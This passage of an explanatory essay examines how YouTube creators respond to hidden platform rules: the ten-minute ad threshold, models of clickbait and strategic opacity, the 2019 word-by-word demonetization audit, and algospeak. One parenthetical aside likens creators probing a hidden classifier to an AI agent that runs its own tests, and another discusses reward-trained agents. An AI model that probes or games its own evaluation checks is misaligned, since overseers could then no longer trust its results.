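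Kerkhof's explanation is that ads deter viewers as a price would. Many channels cover popular subjects, so a viewer annoyed by a third ad break can easily find a similar video with fewer. A channel with an unusual subject has less competition and can show more ads without losing its audience. Kerkhof found that affected channels had fewer distinct commenters per comment, which is consistent with a more loyal audience, although commenters are only a rough guide to viewers.

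The change in subjects came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers. Smaller channels also lengthened their videos when they were close to the threshold, but the effect on their subjects was near zero. Kerkhof suggests that changing subject takes effort, and perhaps makes the work less enjoyable, so it is worthwhile only for creators with a large enough audience. Being close to ten minutes made little difference to channels that published music, comedy or "Let's Play" gameplay videos, probably because a song cannot easily be made five minutes longer.

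Several checks support the causal interpretation. Earlier video length had no clear relation to changes in subject before November 2015, and it had little effect on channels without advertising. But the size of the effect depends on what counts as mainstream. When Kerkhof counted only the top 0.5% of keywords, the fall was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. With the top 2%, it was about a third larger than the main estimate. The estimate also applies only to channels that crossed the threshold because it was within easy reach. Kerkhof notes that this excludes the stars who already knew the rule.

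### Is making a longer video gaming?

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as strategic behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a reward than they are, and exclude cases where people really do become more eligible. By this definition, a creator who adds three minutes of repetition to a seven-minute video is gaming, while one who adds three useful minutes is responding to an incentive. Neither has falsified anything, since both videos really are ten minutes long.

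The bunching shows that creators chose lengths with the threshold in mind, but it doesn't show what they filled the time with. Some of it was probably padding. When YouTube lowered the threshold in 2020, publishers told Digiday that they would no longer have to extend videos just to earn more from ads (*YouTube’s lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers*).

Viewers' reactions are hard to interpret. Likes made up about 91% of all likes and dislikes on the videos in Kerkhof's sample, and crossing the threshold lowered that share by about four percentage points. Viewers may have disliked the padding or the new subjects, or they may have enjoyed the videos and disliked the interruptions. Views rose, by 20% or more in most estimates, but the instrumented estimate became weak once Kerkhof allowed each channel its own trend. Kerkhof also notes that YouTube takes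 a share of the advertising income and might therefore have recommended videos with more ads more often. In that case, the extra views would be little evidence of whether viewers liked them.

The rule about ad breaks also led creators to cover a wider range of subjects, which many viewers would presumably welcome. Affected channels used about ten more distinct keywords a month, an increase of roughly 29%, and published about two more videos. It is less clear that YouTube as a whole became more varied. The number of distinct keywords across all German channels nearly doubled, but new channels were joining all the time, and videos remained about as concentrated on the most-used keywords as before.

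In July 2020, YouTube cut the minimum length for multiple ad breaks from ten minutes to eight. The company said it wanted more videos to qualify, Tubefilter reported. It also turned on mid-video ads by default on all eligible videos, even for creators who had opted out, although they could opt out again. Digiday suggested that YouTube might also have wanted to discourage padding. If so, the change could only partly work. A creator with eight minutes of material no longer has a reason to stretch it to ten, but a creator with six minutes now has to add only two minutes instead of four.

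### A model of quality and clickbait

Padding and good material can both make a video longer, and a ranking system that counts minutes cannot easily separate them. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Creators in the model can raise engagement by making better work or by using tricks, and they compete for a platform's recommendation. A simple version has five parts:

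- Quality, $q$, is effort that raises engagement and benefits the viewer, such as checking facts.
- Gaming tricks, $g$, raise engagement but make the result worse for the viewer, such as sensational wording.
- Engagement is $q + g$, so the platform counts both equally.
- The creator's cost is $q + \gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Tricks are therefore cheaper than quality.
- The viewer's benefit is $q - g/t + \alpha$, where $t$ is the viewer's tolerance for tricks and $\alpha$ is the benefit of something made with no effort at all.

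Each creator makes one item without seeing what the others have made. The viewer will watch an item only if its benefit is at least zero, meaning watching it is no worse than doing something else. The platform recommends the most engaging of the items that pass this test. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator, and all creators bear their own costs whether or not they are recommended.

For example, when $t = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the viewer stays only if $g$ is at most $q$. A creator with $q = 1$ can use tricks up to $g = 1$ and reach an engagement of 2. A creator with $q = 2$ can use tricks up to $g = 2$ and reach 4. The better video wins the recommendation but contains twice as much gaming. The viewer gets zero benefit from either video, because the tricks cancel out the quality.

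This example shows only the limit that viewers place on tricks, not the quality a creator would choose, which depends on costs and on what rivals do. If all creators made the same effort, one could win by doing slightly more. If they kept outdoing each other, the costs would eventually exceed the value of winning, and a creator would do better to make no effort. In the equilibrium that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, creators therefore randomize their effort so that rivals cannot predict it.

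If all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks and tricks take effort, then in equilibrium an item with more tricks always has at least as much quality as one with fewer. This is because creators use quality to keep viewers whom the tricks would otherwise put off. If there are several kinds of viewer, the pattern is guaranteed only among items aimed at the same kind.

The platform's choice of ranking also affects what creators make. The table gives results from the paper's formulas for two creators, with $t = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, so that even an effortless video is worth watching.

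| Recommendation method | Average quality watched | Average viewer benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free ($\gamma = 0$) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, tricks half the cost of quality ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what people watch. When tricks take no effort, every creator uses as many as viewers will tolerate, so creators can get ahead only by improving quality. When tricks take effort, creators have less left to put into quality. With these numbers, each creator then has a 50% chance of making something with tricks and no quality.

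Viewers are nevertheless slightly better off when tricks take a lot of effort, because some creators then use fewer than viewers would put up with. "Quality" in this model counts only the creator's useful effort, not the harm that tricks do, so average quality can fall without leaving viewers worse off overall.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always does worse than random recommendation when viewers are alike and $\alpha$ is positive. A random system rewards neither tricks nor quality, so creators make no effort and viewers get the full benefit of an effortless video. Engagement ranking makes creators work harder, but their tricks use up the viewer's benefit.

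Engagement ranking can even fail to maximize engagement. If viewers differ widely in their tolerance for clickbait, creators aim at separate groups. Each creator can expect to win only a small share of viewers, so has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which ranking by quality produces more total engagement than ranking by engagement. This cannot happen in the simple version of the model, where all viewers are alike.

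### How realistic is the model?

Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between gaming and quality using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about tweets in their feeds. They measured gaming by how angry a tweet's author seemed, rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. In the personalized feed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the chronological feed it was 0.09, and for non-political tweets in that feed it was practically zero.

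These correlations are weak, and the choice of measures is a bigger problem. Likes are a form of engagement, so if angry tweets get more likes because anger attracts attention, the data will show a positive correlation even when the angry tweets are no better than the others. The results fit the model, but they would also fit a world in which tricks work regardless of quality. A better test would ask independent raters to judge quality without seeing the number of likes.

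The model also assumes that viewers know how good an item is before they decide to watch it, a simplification that Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption rules out deceptions like the bedroom Wimbledon video. The model better fits a creator with regular viewers, who know roughly what to expect and will leave if the tricks become too annoying. Even an excellent channel may use exaggerated thumbnails, because its regular viewers will forgive them.

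The result about random recommendation depends heavily on $\alpha$, the value of an effortless video. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, random choice and engagement ranking both leave viewers with zero benefit in the basic model. The model also ignores differences in viewers' interests. A real recommendation system, unlike a random one, helps a tennis fan find tennis, and this could easily outweigh the harm from tricks. Immorlica and colleagues find cases with two kinds of viewer in which engagement ranking does better than random choice.

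The model also assumes that creators know exactly how the platform measures engagement and how viewers will respond. YouTube's creators know much less. The model therefore cannot directly show what happens when a platform hides its ranking formula. Immorlica and colleagues still argue that publishing the formula would make gaming take less effort, since creators would no longer have to work out what it rewards. In the model, average quality rises when gaming takes less effort, so they suggest that transparency could also raise quality.

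This argument has two weak points. First, secrecy may also make it harder to find out which kinds of quality the platform rewards, so publishing the formula could make both tricks and quality easier to produce. Second, as the table shows, easier tricks can raise quality while making viewers worse off. The case for transparency is therefore stronger if the aim is to encourage useful effort than if it is to give viewers a better experience.

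### Keeping the rules vague

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued for hiding the rules in 1830. He wrote that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject an examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites his argument alongside the modern example of *U.S. News*, which published the exact weights in its ranking of American law schools. In response, some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

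Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the employer pays the same rate for both, the worker does only the easier task. The employer can't solve this by paying more for the harder task without knowing which one it is. If the employer offers a choice of contracts, the worker can pick the one that pays more for the easier task.

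The employer's alternative is to toss a coin to decide which task will earn the higher rate, without telling the worker the result in advance. In the simplest case, the other task earns nothing. A worker who has done only one task then has a 50% chance of earning nothing for it. Someone who dislikes risk will do some of both. If $e_1$ is the effort on the easier task and $e_2$ the effort on the harder one, the difference between them is

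$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}$$

as long as the worker does some of each. Here $\lambda$ is how many times more costly the harder task is, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\beta$ is the rate of pay. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more and $\beta$ is 1. With $r = 1$, the worker puts 0.31 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. With $r = 4$, the split is a much more even 0.23 and 0.19. If $r$ is below about 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task entirely, just as under the open contract.

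The employer must pay a risk-averse worker more to accept uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better for the employer unless three conditions hold: the worker knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't, the worker is sufficiently averse to risk, and the employer has a strong enough need for both tasks. Even when all three hold, the coin toss may not be better for the employer.

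The result also depends on a simple pay formula, in which each possible contract pays a fixed amount per unit of each task. If the employer could use a formula of any complexity, an open contract could give the worker the same incentives at a lower cost. Ederer and colleagues defend the coin toss on the grounds that people find complicated contracts hard to understand. That difficulty matters less to a platform, whose ranking formula is already complicated.

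YouTube plausibly meets the three conditions when it rewards both a title that attracts viewers and a video that satisfies them. It wants both, it can't tell which a particular creator finds easier, and many creators depend on a steady income. Vague weights might then discourage a creator from working only on titles. But creators, unlike the worker, don't know the possible contracts and their odds. They may concentrate on whichever number they can see, as they did when YouTube moved to watch time.

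Vague weights also don't stop a trick that raises every measure at once. If a bot can click on a video and play it to the end, its owner doesn't need to know how YouTube weighs clicks against watch time. Another problem is that reinforcement learning usually raises the average score regardless of risk, so an AI agent trained with randomly changing weights would have no reason to hedge as the worker does, unless the designer built one into the reward.

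The two theories reach different conclusions partly because they define gaming differently. For Ederer and colleagues, gaming is doing too much of one useful task and too little of another. Hiding the formula creates uncertainty, which can restore the balance if the people doing the tasks dislike risk. For Immorlica and colleagues, gaming directly harms the viewer. Publishing the formula can help when creators put effort into guesswork that would otherwise go into quality, and when viewers tolerate tricks only if the quality makes up for them.

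### When secrecy makes decisions worse

Hiding a rule can also hurt the organization that made it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model a decision-maker who decides whether each of a series of applicants qualifies. Applicants can change how they look on paper. They cannot see the current rule but know the old ones, like students who know last year's admission cut-off.

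Applicants who cannot meet a public rule have no reason to change anything, but if the rule is hidden, they may alter their applications to suit an outdated one, which leaves the decision-maker with less reliable information. Shao and colleagues prove that in the worst case this multiplies the number of wrong decisions, by a factor that can grow with how long applicants remember old rules or with how many different applicants can make themselves look the same.

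Their result applies when some rule would sort everyone correctly even after people had responded to it. An organization that could find such a rule could publish it with little risk. YouTube has no known formula that separates satisfying videos from disappointing ones after creators have adapted, so secrecy could still be useful. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes the "price of opacity", the difference in error between a hidden rule and a public one. This difference can be positive or negative, so theory alone doesn't settle which policy is better.

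Cofone and Strandburg offer a more practical test. They argue that disclosing a rule can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions hold. The measure must be a loose enough proxy to leave room for gaming. The disclosed information must concern something people can change, and changing it must be worthwhile for them. Finally, the change must raise the measure without making the person more deserving.

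The ten-minute rule easily met the first two conditions, because length is a poor guide to how many ads a video should carry, and creators control length. Whether it met the third depended on the channel, since a comedian would have had to ruin a joke to reach ten minutes. Whether it met the fourth depended on what creators put in the extra time. The bunching Kerkhof found is good evidence that knowing the rule changed creators' behaviour, and so that ignorance had prevented some padding. But secrecy also gave an advantage to stars who already knew the rule, because they could use it and other creators could not.

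YouTube now publishes the eight-minute threshold but not the details of how it places ads. Since May 2025, it has shown more ads at natural breaks, such as pauses, and fewer where they would interrupt, a change it announced that January (YouTube, 2025). YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos* explains that creators can choose where to place ads and that the system marks in red the positions unlikely to get one. After a creator moves an ad break, the feedback usually updates within minutes.

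Creators can therefore learn by trial and error what the system accepts, without seeing the formula. They can move an ad to an existing pause, which is what YouTube wants, or edit a pause into the video to make room for an ad. Adding a pause looks more like gaming, but if it makes the interruption less annoying, viewers may be better off too.

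## How creators tested YouTube's demonetization system word by word

YouTube demonetizes a video when it limits or removes the video's advertising income. These decisions are supposed to follow the company's advertiser-friendly guidelines, which restrict swearing, violence, sexual content and sensitive subjects. YouTube publishes the guidelines but not how the software that applies them works. Creators see the result as an icon on their dashboard, where a yellow dollar sign means few ads or none.

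### Checking a video before anyone sees it

Most of a video's views come in the first day or two. As Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, this is also when demonetization and appeals usually happen, so a creator who wins an appeal may already have lost much of the income.

Creators could avoid this by getting the decision early. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as of mid-2020. A creator could upload a video as unlisted, which hid it from the general public but let the software examine it. An automated decision arrived in 20 to 60 minutes. The creator could then publish the video, ask for a human review, or edit it and try again.

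This gave creators repeated access to a hidden classifier before they had anything to lose except time. Suppose one word in an eight-word title is causing the refusal. A creator who replaces half of the suspect words at each attempt can find it in three attempts, or three hours at most, without knowing how the software works. (An AI agent that can run its own tests has a similar opportunity, which a later section covers.)

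*How advertiser-friendly is my video?* (Ma and Kou, 2021) analysed about 3,000 discussion threads from Reddit's YouTube forum. One creator wrote about changing a title and thumbnail over a week until the ads came back. Another uploaded Wednesday's video on Monday to leave time for an appeal. A third creator's flagged video regained its ads, then lost them again within an hour or two. YouTube also re-evaluated videos on its own, especially in the first 48 hours, so the creator who spent a week changing a title and thumbnail can't be sure that the changes brought the ads back. Finding out which words mattered required a more systematic test.

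### The creators' audit of 2019

Three people tested YouTube's demonetization system word by word in the summer of 2019. According to The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds*, Andrew, who ran the channel YouTube Analyzed, tried about 15,300 words by hand between 2 June and 5 July, roughly 450 a day. The words came from Webster's Dictionary, Urban Dictionary and Google search results. Sealow, the head of a research firm, then tested 14,000 words automatically through YouTube's data interface. Een, of the commentary channel Nerd City, helped produce the video that announced the results.

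The creators tested each word by making it the title of an unlisted clip that lasted a second or two and contained nothing advertisers should have objected to. If YouTube refused ads, the title was the most likely reason. Kingsley and colleagues report that the resulting list had about 900 demonetizing words. They counted 51 words related to gender, 33 to disability, 17 to sexual orientation and 16 to race in the creators' spreadsheet. The list also included "audit", "bias" and "evidence".

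Some results were hard to make sense of. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency* reported that YouTube always demonetized "abortion" but never "abortions". It also demonetized "bold" and "Colorado", but not some homophobic slurs. "Gay" was consistently demonetized, while "lesbian", "bisexual" and "queer" gave mixed results.

Sealow inferred that the software gives every video a hidden score between 0 and 1, representing its confidence that the video should not carry ads, and refuses ads when the score is above some threshold. Sealow gave 0.35 as an example threshold. If so, words that put a clip's score close to the threshold could give mixed results.

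If Sealow was right, a word that makes a nearly empty clip lose its ads might not do the same to an ordinary video. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clip starts with a score of 0.25 because the software has so little information about it, and an ordinary cookery video starts at 0.05. A word that adds 0.15 takes the clip to 0.40 and the cookery video to 0.20, so only the clip loses its ads. One of the creators in Ma and Kou's threads also believed that the software refuses ads "to be safe" when it lacks information. Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019) noted that the auditors asked people to treat their list as a reference for working out why a video had lost its ads, not as a list of "banned words".

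The audit's paired test is more informative. Kingsley and colleagues report that the creators took 100 titles from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ", after checking that the original videos seemed to follow YouTube's rules. Tubefilter, however, describes the titles as made up. YouTube demonetized 33 of the videos the creators uploaded with these titles, including "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married" (Lothian-McLean, 2019, *YouTube comes under criticism for 'demonetising queer content'*). When the creators replaced the LGBTQ terms with words such as "friend" and "happy" and uploaded the videos again, none of the 33 lost its ads.

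The words almost certainly mattered, and erratic software is an unlikely explanation. Even if each of the 33 had a 50% chance of passing on a second attempt, the probability that all of them would pass is about one in 8.6 billion, assuming independent decisions.

How much the LGBTQ terms mattered for ordinary videos is much less clear. Videos with the other 67 titles kept their ads despite the terms, so the terms alone were not enough to cause demonetization. The clips had almost no content that could have counted in their favor, and they came from a single undisclosed channel. Kingsley and colleagues describe the audit in detail but did not replicate it or verify its results.

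### YouTube's reply

YouTube told Tubefilter that it had no list of LGBTQ-related words that trigger demonetization. It said it used machine learning to apply its guidelines, that the software sometimes made mistakes, and that successful appeals helped improve it. It also said it tested every new monetization classifier on videos from LGBTQ creators, compared the results with those for YouTube as a whole, and was treating both fairly.

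This reply is compatible with the creators' results. A classifier can learn to associate a word with demonetization even if nobody has put the word on a list. Sealow suspected that this had happened because human reviewers had demonetized both sexual videos by some LGBTQ creators and hateful videos about LGBTQ people. Software trained on those decisions could learn to flag the words those videos shared. Another possible source of the association, according to the creators' report, was news videos about attacks on LGBTQ people, such as the Pulse nightclub shooting. Sealow and Een said they did not think YouTube was deliberately homophobic.

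YouTube's fairness tests could also have been accurate but measured something different from the creators' tests. The company compared samples of real videos, in which sound, pictures and a longer title might outweigh one suspicious word. The creators' test videos contained little else for the software to analyze.

A group of LGBTQ creators had sued YouTube that summer, partly over demonetization. The Star (2025) reported that the lawsuit was dismissed and that YouTube maintains it has never had a policy of demonetizing LGBTQ content.

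### Watching 350,000 videos from outside

Dunna and colleagues had no access to creators' dashboards, but they could infer from a video's web page whether it was monetized, because until November 2020 YouTube showed ads only on videos that earned money for their creators. When YouTube planned to show ads, the page's code contained two variables, "adTimeOffset" and "playerAds". The researchers' program loaded each page five times in a row and counted a video as non-monetized only if the variables were missing every time. It repeated this check at least once every two hours.

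Between 22 July and 9 September 2020, the program tracked 354,884 new videos from almost 10,000 channels. Most of the videos came from channels that had appeared on YouTube's Trending page. The researchers also looked for controversial channels by collecting YouTube links from political forums on Reddit and from forums that Reddit had banned or restricted.

Only 0.48% of the videos lost their ads after publication. More than a quarter of these later got them back, which the researchers take as a sign that the software often made mistakes. Smaller channels had a harder time:

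| Subscribers | Videos that lost ads | Share of those that regained them | Median time to final status, if ads returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 hours |
| More than 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 hours |

Part of this difference is deliberate, because YouTube says it prioritizes human review of videos with a lot of traffic. Larger channels may also appeal more often, though the researchers could not see whether they did. The timing also matters, because YouTube was relying more on automated moderation while the pandemic kept human reviewers away.

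The 0.48% figure can miss videos that YouTube refused to monetize. If a creator got a yellow icon on an unlisted upload and fixed the title before publishing, the data would show the video as always having carried ads. Another 11% of videos never carried ads during the study, and the researchers could not tell whether YouTube had refused them or the creators had chosen not to run ads.

Dunna and colleagues also estimated what losing ads does to a channel's audience. They divided the views a channel gained in the seven days after a video lost its ads by the views gained in the seven days before. For 226 such videos, the average ratio was about 0.90, a fall of 9.9%. For a comparison group of 77,166 videos that kept their ads, measured around an arbitrary date, the average change was a rise of 1.9%. The difference is an estimated loss of 11.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to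 21.5).

The loss was concentrated in channels with 100,000 to 1 million subscribers, where it was about 30 points. For smaller and larger channels, the estimates were positive but not clearly different from zero. The smallest channels waited longest to get their ads back, but this study gives no good evidence that they also lost views.

Even for the middle group, something other than demonetization might explain the fall. For example, a disturbing subject could make a video lose its ads and also put off viewers. Dunna and colleagues tried to compare videos on similar subjects, but only 88 of the 226 had usable captions, and those 88 were unrepresentative.

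No word in a title led to demonetization every time. The highest rate was 30%, for "spiderman", and several other words near the top suggested copyright disputes over sport or films. Videos with LGBTQ terms in their captions lost their ads at about the normal rate, but there were only 740 of them. About four would be expected to lose their ads at that rate, so only a very large difference would have stood out.

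More troubling, about 4.2% of videos about Islam lost their ads, compared with 0.5% of videos overall. Only 2% of the affected videos about Islam got their ads back, compared with 30% of affected videos overall. The researchers looked at examples and could not find a reason.

### What creators and researchers could each learn

The creators could change one word and leave everything else the same, so they could show that the word affected the decision. They also saw decisions on videos they hadn't published. But they couldn't see how often real videos lost their ads, or whether YouTube handled other channels' appeals more quickly.

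Dunna and colleagues could compare thousands of channels and notice patterns that no single creator would see, such as the one for Islam, but they couldn't change a video's title to find the cause. A creator who makes videos about Islam could have tested some possible causes in an afternoon, but creators and researchers would first have to share what they know. Creators often don't share it even with each other. One of the 20 creators Kingsley and colleagues interviewed thought people mostly heard about problems in their own genre, and few of the 20 knew about the 2019 audit.

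Studying demonetization from outside has since become harder. In November 2020, YouTube began showing ads on videos that earn nothing for their creators, so an ad no longer proves that a creator is getting paid. Checking for ads was already slow, because YouTube doesn't show one on every visit. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022), a study of advertising on conspiracy videos, treated a video as probably demonetized if at least 30 visits produced no ads. Conspiracy videos that did carry ads showed them on about 20% of visits, so the chance of seeing none in 30 visits was only about 1 in 800. This method takes 30 visits to classify each video, whereas creators can see a video's status from its icon.

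### Word lists, new spellings and avoided subjects

After hearing about the audit, one creator in Kingsley and colleagues' study decided to check its spreadsheet before making any video. TikTok creators also share documents listing hundreds of words that they believe TikTok's moderation software penalizes, according to the digital rights group EFF. Their evidence is usually weaker, because a post that gets few views may simply be unpopular.

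Creators also replace the suspect words. *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time* (Lorenz, 2022) describes the code words people use to stop platforms from removing their posts or showing them to fewer people. "Unalive" stands for "dead" and "SA" for "sexual assault". The Verge reported that the YouTuber Petty Paige would flash a yellow dollar sign on screen to let fans know that a linked document explained the odd wording.

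It is hard to know how much of this is necessary. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) studied altered words in the captions of more than 200,000 film-recap videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels, most of which were also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People alter their words according to what they think the software does. A creator who publishes on both platforms may carry over a spelling meant for one to the other, where it could be pointless. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a researcher pointed out that TikTok publishes no statistics on its moderation that would let creators check. The same research found that people of all backgrounds censored their own language on TikTok, but those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalized groups.

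Other creators avoid the subject. A film reviewer who covered a period romance between two women told Kingsley and colleagues about deliberately leaving "lesbian" and "LGBT" out of the tags. The reviewer also considered the risk of demonetization when choosing films. Some LGBTQ creators said YouTube had not demonetized them because they didn't make videos about LGBTQ subjects, partly for fear of losing income. Audits of published videos can't count the videos that creators decided not to make.

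Avoiding words may also make the software worse. YouTube says it learns from successful appeals, so a creator who appeals a mistaken decision gives it a useful correction. Someone who replaces "lesbian" with "friend" gets the ads back sooner, but YouTube never receives the example of a harmless video with "lesbian" in its title. Kingsley and colleagues also worry that if creators leave marginalized groups out of ordinary videos, the software's examples of those groups will come mostly from negative ones.

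### Escaping a mistake or hiding a violation

If the film review followed the guidelines, the reviewer was trying to escape a wrong decision. This isn't gaming by Cofone and Strandburg's definition, because the video was eligible for ads and the missing tags did not make it look more eligible than it was. But the missing tags would have made the review harder to find for viewers looking for films about lesbians.

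People also use the same methods to post material that platforms are right to ban. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how people who promote eating disorders alter forbidden terms, or communicate through images and sounds that only members of the group recognise. When platforms ban more terms, users invent new ones or stop relying on text.

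*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) analyses this as a trade-off. The paper assumes a speaker with malicious intentions who wants people to understand a message without software detecting it. If the speaker changes the wording too little, the software will detect the message, but if they change it too much, the intended audience won't understand it. The film reviewer faces the same trade-off but has no malicious intent.

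A platform can't tell from an altered word such as "unalive" whether a speaker is encouraging suicide or talking about surviving an attempt, so software taught to recognise the word may catch both. To separate them, the platform has to judge what the video is about, and its difficulty in doing that led to the original mistakes.

Platforms argue that they must keep their criteria secret so that spammers and scammers can't exploit them. EFF replies that good security systems should work even when attackers understand them. The comparison with security is imperfect, because a well-designed cipher can be public as long as its users keep a separate key secret, and a classifier that relies on suspicious words has no such key. But the 2019 audit also shows a weakness in the platforms' position, because YouTube kept its criteria secret while letting creators test as many titles as they had time for.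 People who want to hide a violation can use that access as easily as people who want to correct a mistake.

### New rules in 2026

Whether a creator is escaping a mistake or hiding a violation also depends on the rules at the time. Until January 2026, YouTube limited advertising on videos that focused on certain controversial issues, even if the videos were fictional or contained nothing graphic. A creator who disguised the subject of a non-graphic drama about suicide before then was evading a correct decision, even if the rule seemed unreasonable.

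That month, YouTube made such videos eligible for full advertising income. Jamaica Gleaner's *YouTube relaxes monetisation policy on videos with controversial content* (2026) reported that the change covered non-graphic videos that dramatize or discuss suicide, self-harm, abortion, domestic abuse, adult sexual abuse and sexual harassment. Child abuse and eating disorders remained restricted topics. Search Engine Land reported that Conor Kavanagh, who leads YouTube's monetization policy, acknowledged that some groups of creators "feel like they get more yellow icons" because of the subjects that affect them.

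Other rules are more exact. In February 2026, YouTube began allowing ads on videos that show 30-round gun magazines, according to Google's log of changes to the guidelines. The previous limit was 29 rounds. A creator can count rounds before filming, but YouTube has to judge whether a drama about suicide is too graphic, and the creator still has to wait for the icon to learn the result.

The new rules remove one reason to write "unalive" on YouTube, but creators who also post their videos on TikTok may keep using the word because making one version is easier than making two.

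## How creators learn what is rewarded: shared theories and learning from likes

Testing words one at a time, as the creators' audit did in 2019, works when YouTube responds quickly and fairly clearly. Creators get no such response to most of the questions they care about, such as whether to post more often or change subjects. Many build a theory of what the ranking system rewards, usually with help from other creators, and act on it. People can also learn without a theory, by doing more of whatever got them likes.

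### Gossip among beauty vloggers

*Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (Bishop, 2019) studied British beauty vloggers, who film themselves talking about make-up, fashion and their daily lives. Bishop uses "algorithmic gossip" to mean the theories and strategies that the vloggers worked out by talking to each other. Between 2015 and 2018, Bishop followed more than 30 vloggers, each with at least 10,000 YouTube subscribers, across several platforms and at industry events. Bishop also interviewed ten beauty and lifestyle vloggers and nine people in related jobs, such as talent agents.

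The vloggers believed YouTube rewarded frequent uploads and beauty videos. Many creators suspected YouTube had started leaving some new videos out of the subscription box, the page that was supposed to show people everything from the channels they followed. One vlogger thought YouTube kept a "whitelist" of channels to promote on its Trending page, and that her channel was on it.

Some of this talk was public. In January 2016, a vlogger who had just published many videos worried on Twitter that she was putting quantity over quality. Another vlogger reassured her that there was "something in the YouTube playbook" about the algorithm rewarding 15 minutes of content a week. That tweet, which thousands of followers could read, turned a half-remembered piece of guidance into a precise target.

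More of this discussion took place in private messages and closed Facebook groups. One vlogger said that when her views fell, she and her friends would ask each other, "are you having a terrible week too?" This is a sensible way to find out whether a problem affects one channel or many. But the groups for full-time YouTubers admitted only people who already had large audiences. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit, sent its members a log of suspected changes to platforms, but membership cost $75 to $500 a year, and many of the vloggers said they couldn't afford it.

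Vloggers also used their audiences to check what YouTube was showing subscribers. One asked her Instagram followers to vote on whether her latest video had appeared in their subscription boxes. Another asked fans on Twitter for screenshots and got 41, some of them irrelevant. Screenshots are better evidence than votes, because a viewer who votes "I didn't see it" may not have looked. Bishop thinks the screenshots contain evidence that YouTube was changing the subscription box, though the company didn't confirm it.

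The theories affected what people made. Melanie, a successful beauty vlogger, told Bishop that she had started with beauty videos because she had heard they would do well, although she had many other interests. Astrid, who mostly made videos about books, occasionally made one showing the contents of her bag or touring her room. These got about five times as many views as her other videos. She said she enjoyed making them but also hoped they would boost her channel.

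### Selling advice about the algorithm

Creators can also get their theories from professionals. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) examined two Americans who built careers on explaining YouTube's algorithm. Matthew Patrick, known as MatPat, ran a consulting business and a gaming channel with 11 million subscribers. Matt Gielen became known for a 2016 article about reverse engineering the algorithm and then started his own consultancy.

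Both men ran experiments and presented data, but Bishop found that they filled the gaps with assumptions to tell a story about how YouTube works. Bishop calls this mixture "algorithmic lore". The experts presented themselves as YouTube's adversaries, revealing what the company wanted to hide, but they mostly taught creators to make the kind of video that suited YouTube's business.

In *Learning the algorithm*, Urban (2026) used computational analysis to look for common messages in 179 YouTube videos about the platform's algorithm. The videos tended to present reach as something creators could improve by studying their figures, adjusting their strategy and being disciplined. Urban argues that this confuses two abilities, because creators may be able to interpret their figures and form reasonable hypotheses without having a reliable way to control the result. For example, a creator who sees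 on the dashboard that viewers all leave during a long introduction can shorten it, but can't make YouTube recommend the next video to more people.

Urban thinks creators who miss this distinction blame themselves for results they couldn't control and keep trying, because the system seems to respond to them. Creators may also hear a biased selection of advice. Videos about the algorithm compete for views, and one that offers a firm rule probably attracts more people than one explaining that the answer depends on circumstances.

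### How accurate are the theories?

Some of the lore is right. MatPat told viewers that YouTube had stopped ranking videos by clicks because people had exploited the system with thumbnails of breasts. He was referring to the "Reply Girls", a group of women who attracted millions of views this way in 2011 and 2012. YouTube also mentioned such thumbnails in its August 2012 post about the move to ranking by watch time, though it didn't confirm that this group caused the change.

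YouTube announced that watch time mattered, but creators still disagreed about whether to make shorter or longer videos. A creator can know which number the platform counts and still be wrong about how to raise it.

Other beliefs look false, such as the belief that taking a break from uploading lowers a channel's views. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 South Korean YouTubers for *Creator-friendly Algorithms*. One had taken three months off and regretted it, feeling that the algorithm had abandoned her channel. YouTube says it has found no link between upload breaks and view counts, as PPC Land reported. The company's finding is better evidence than one creator's impression, but outsiders can't check it, and the lack of an overall link doesn't prove that breaks never hurt any channel.

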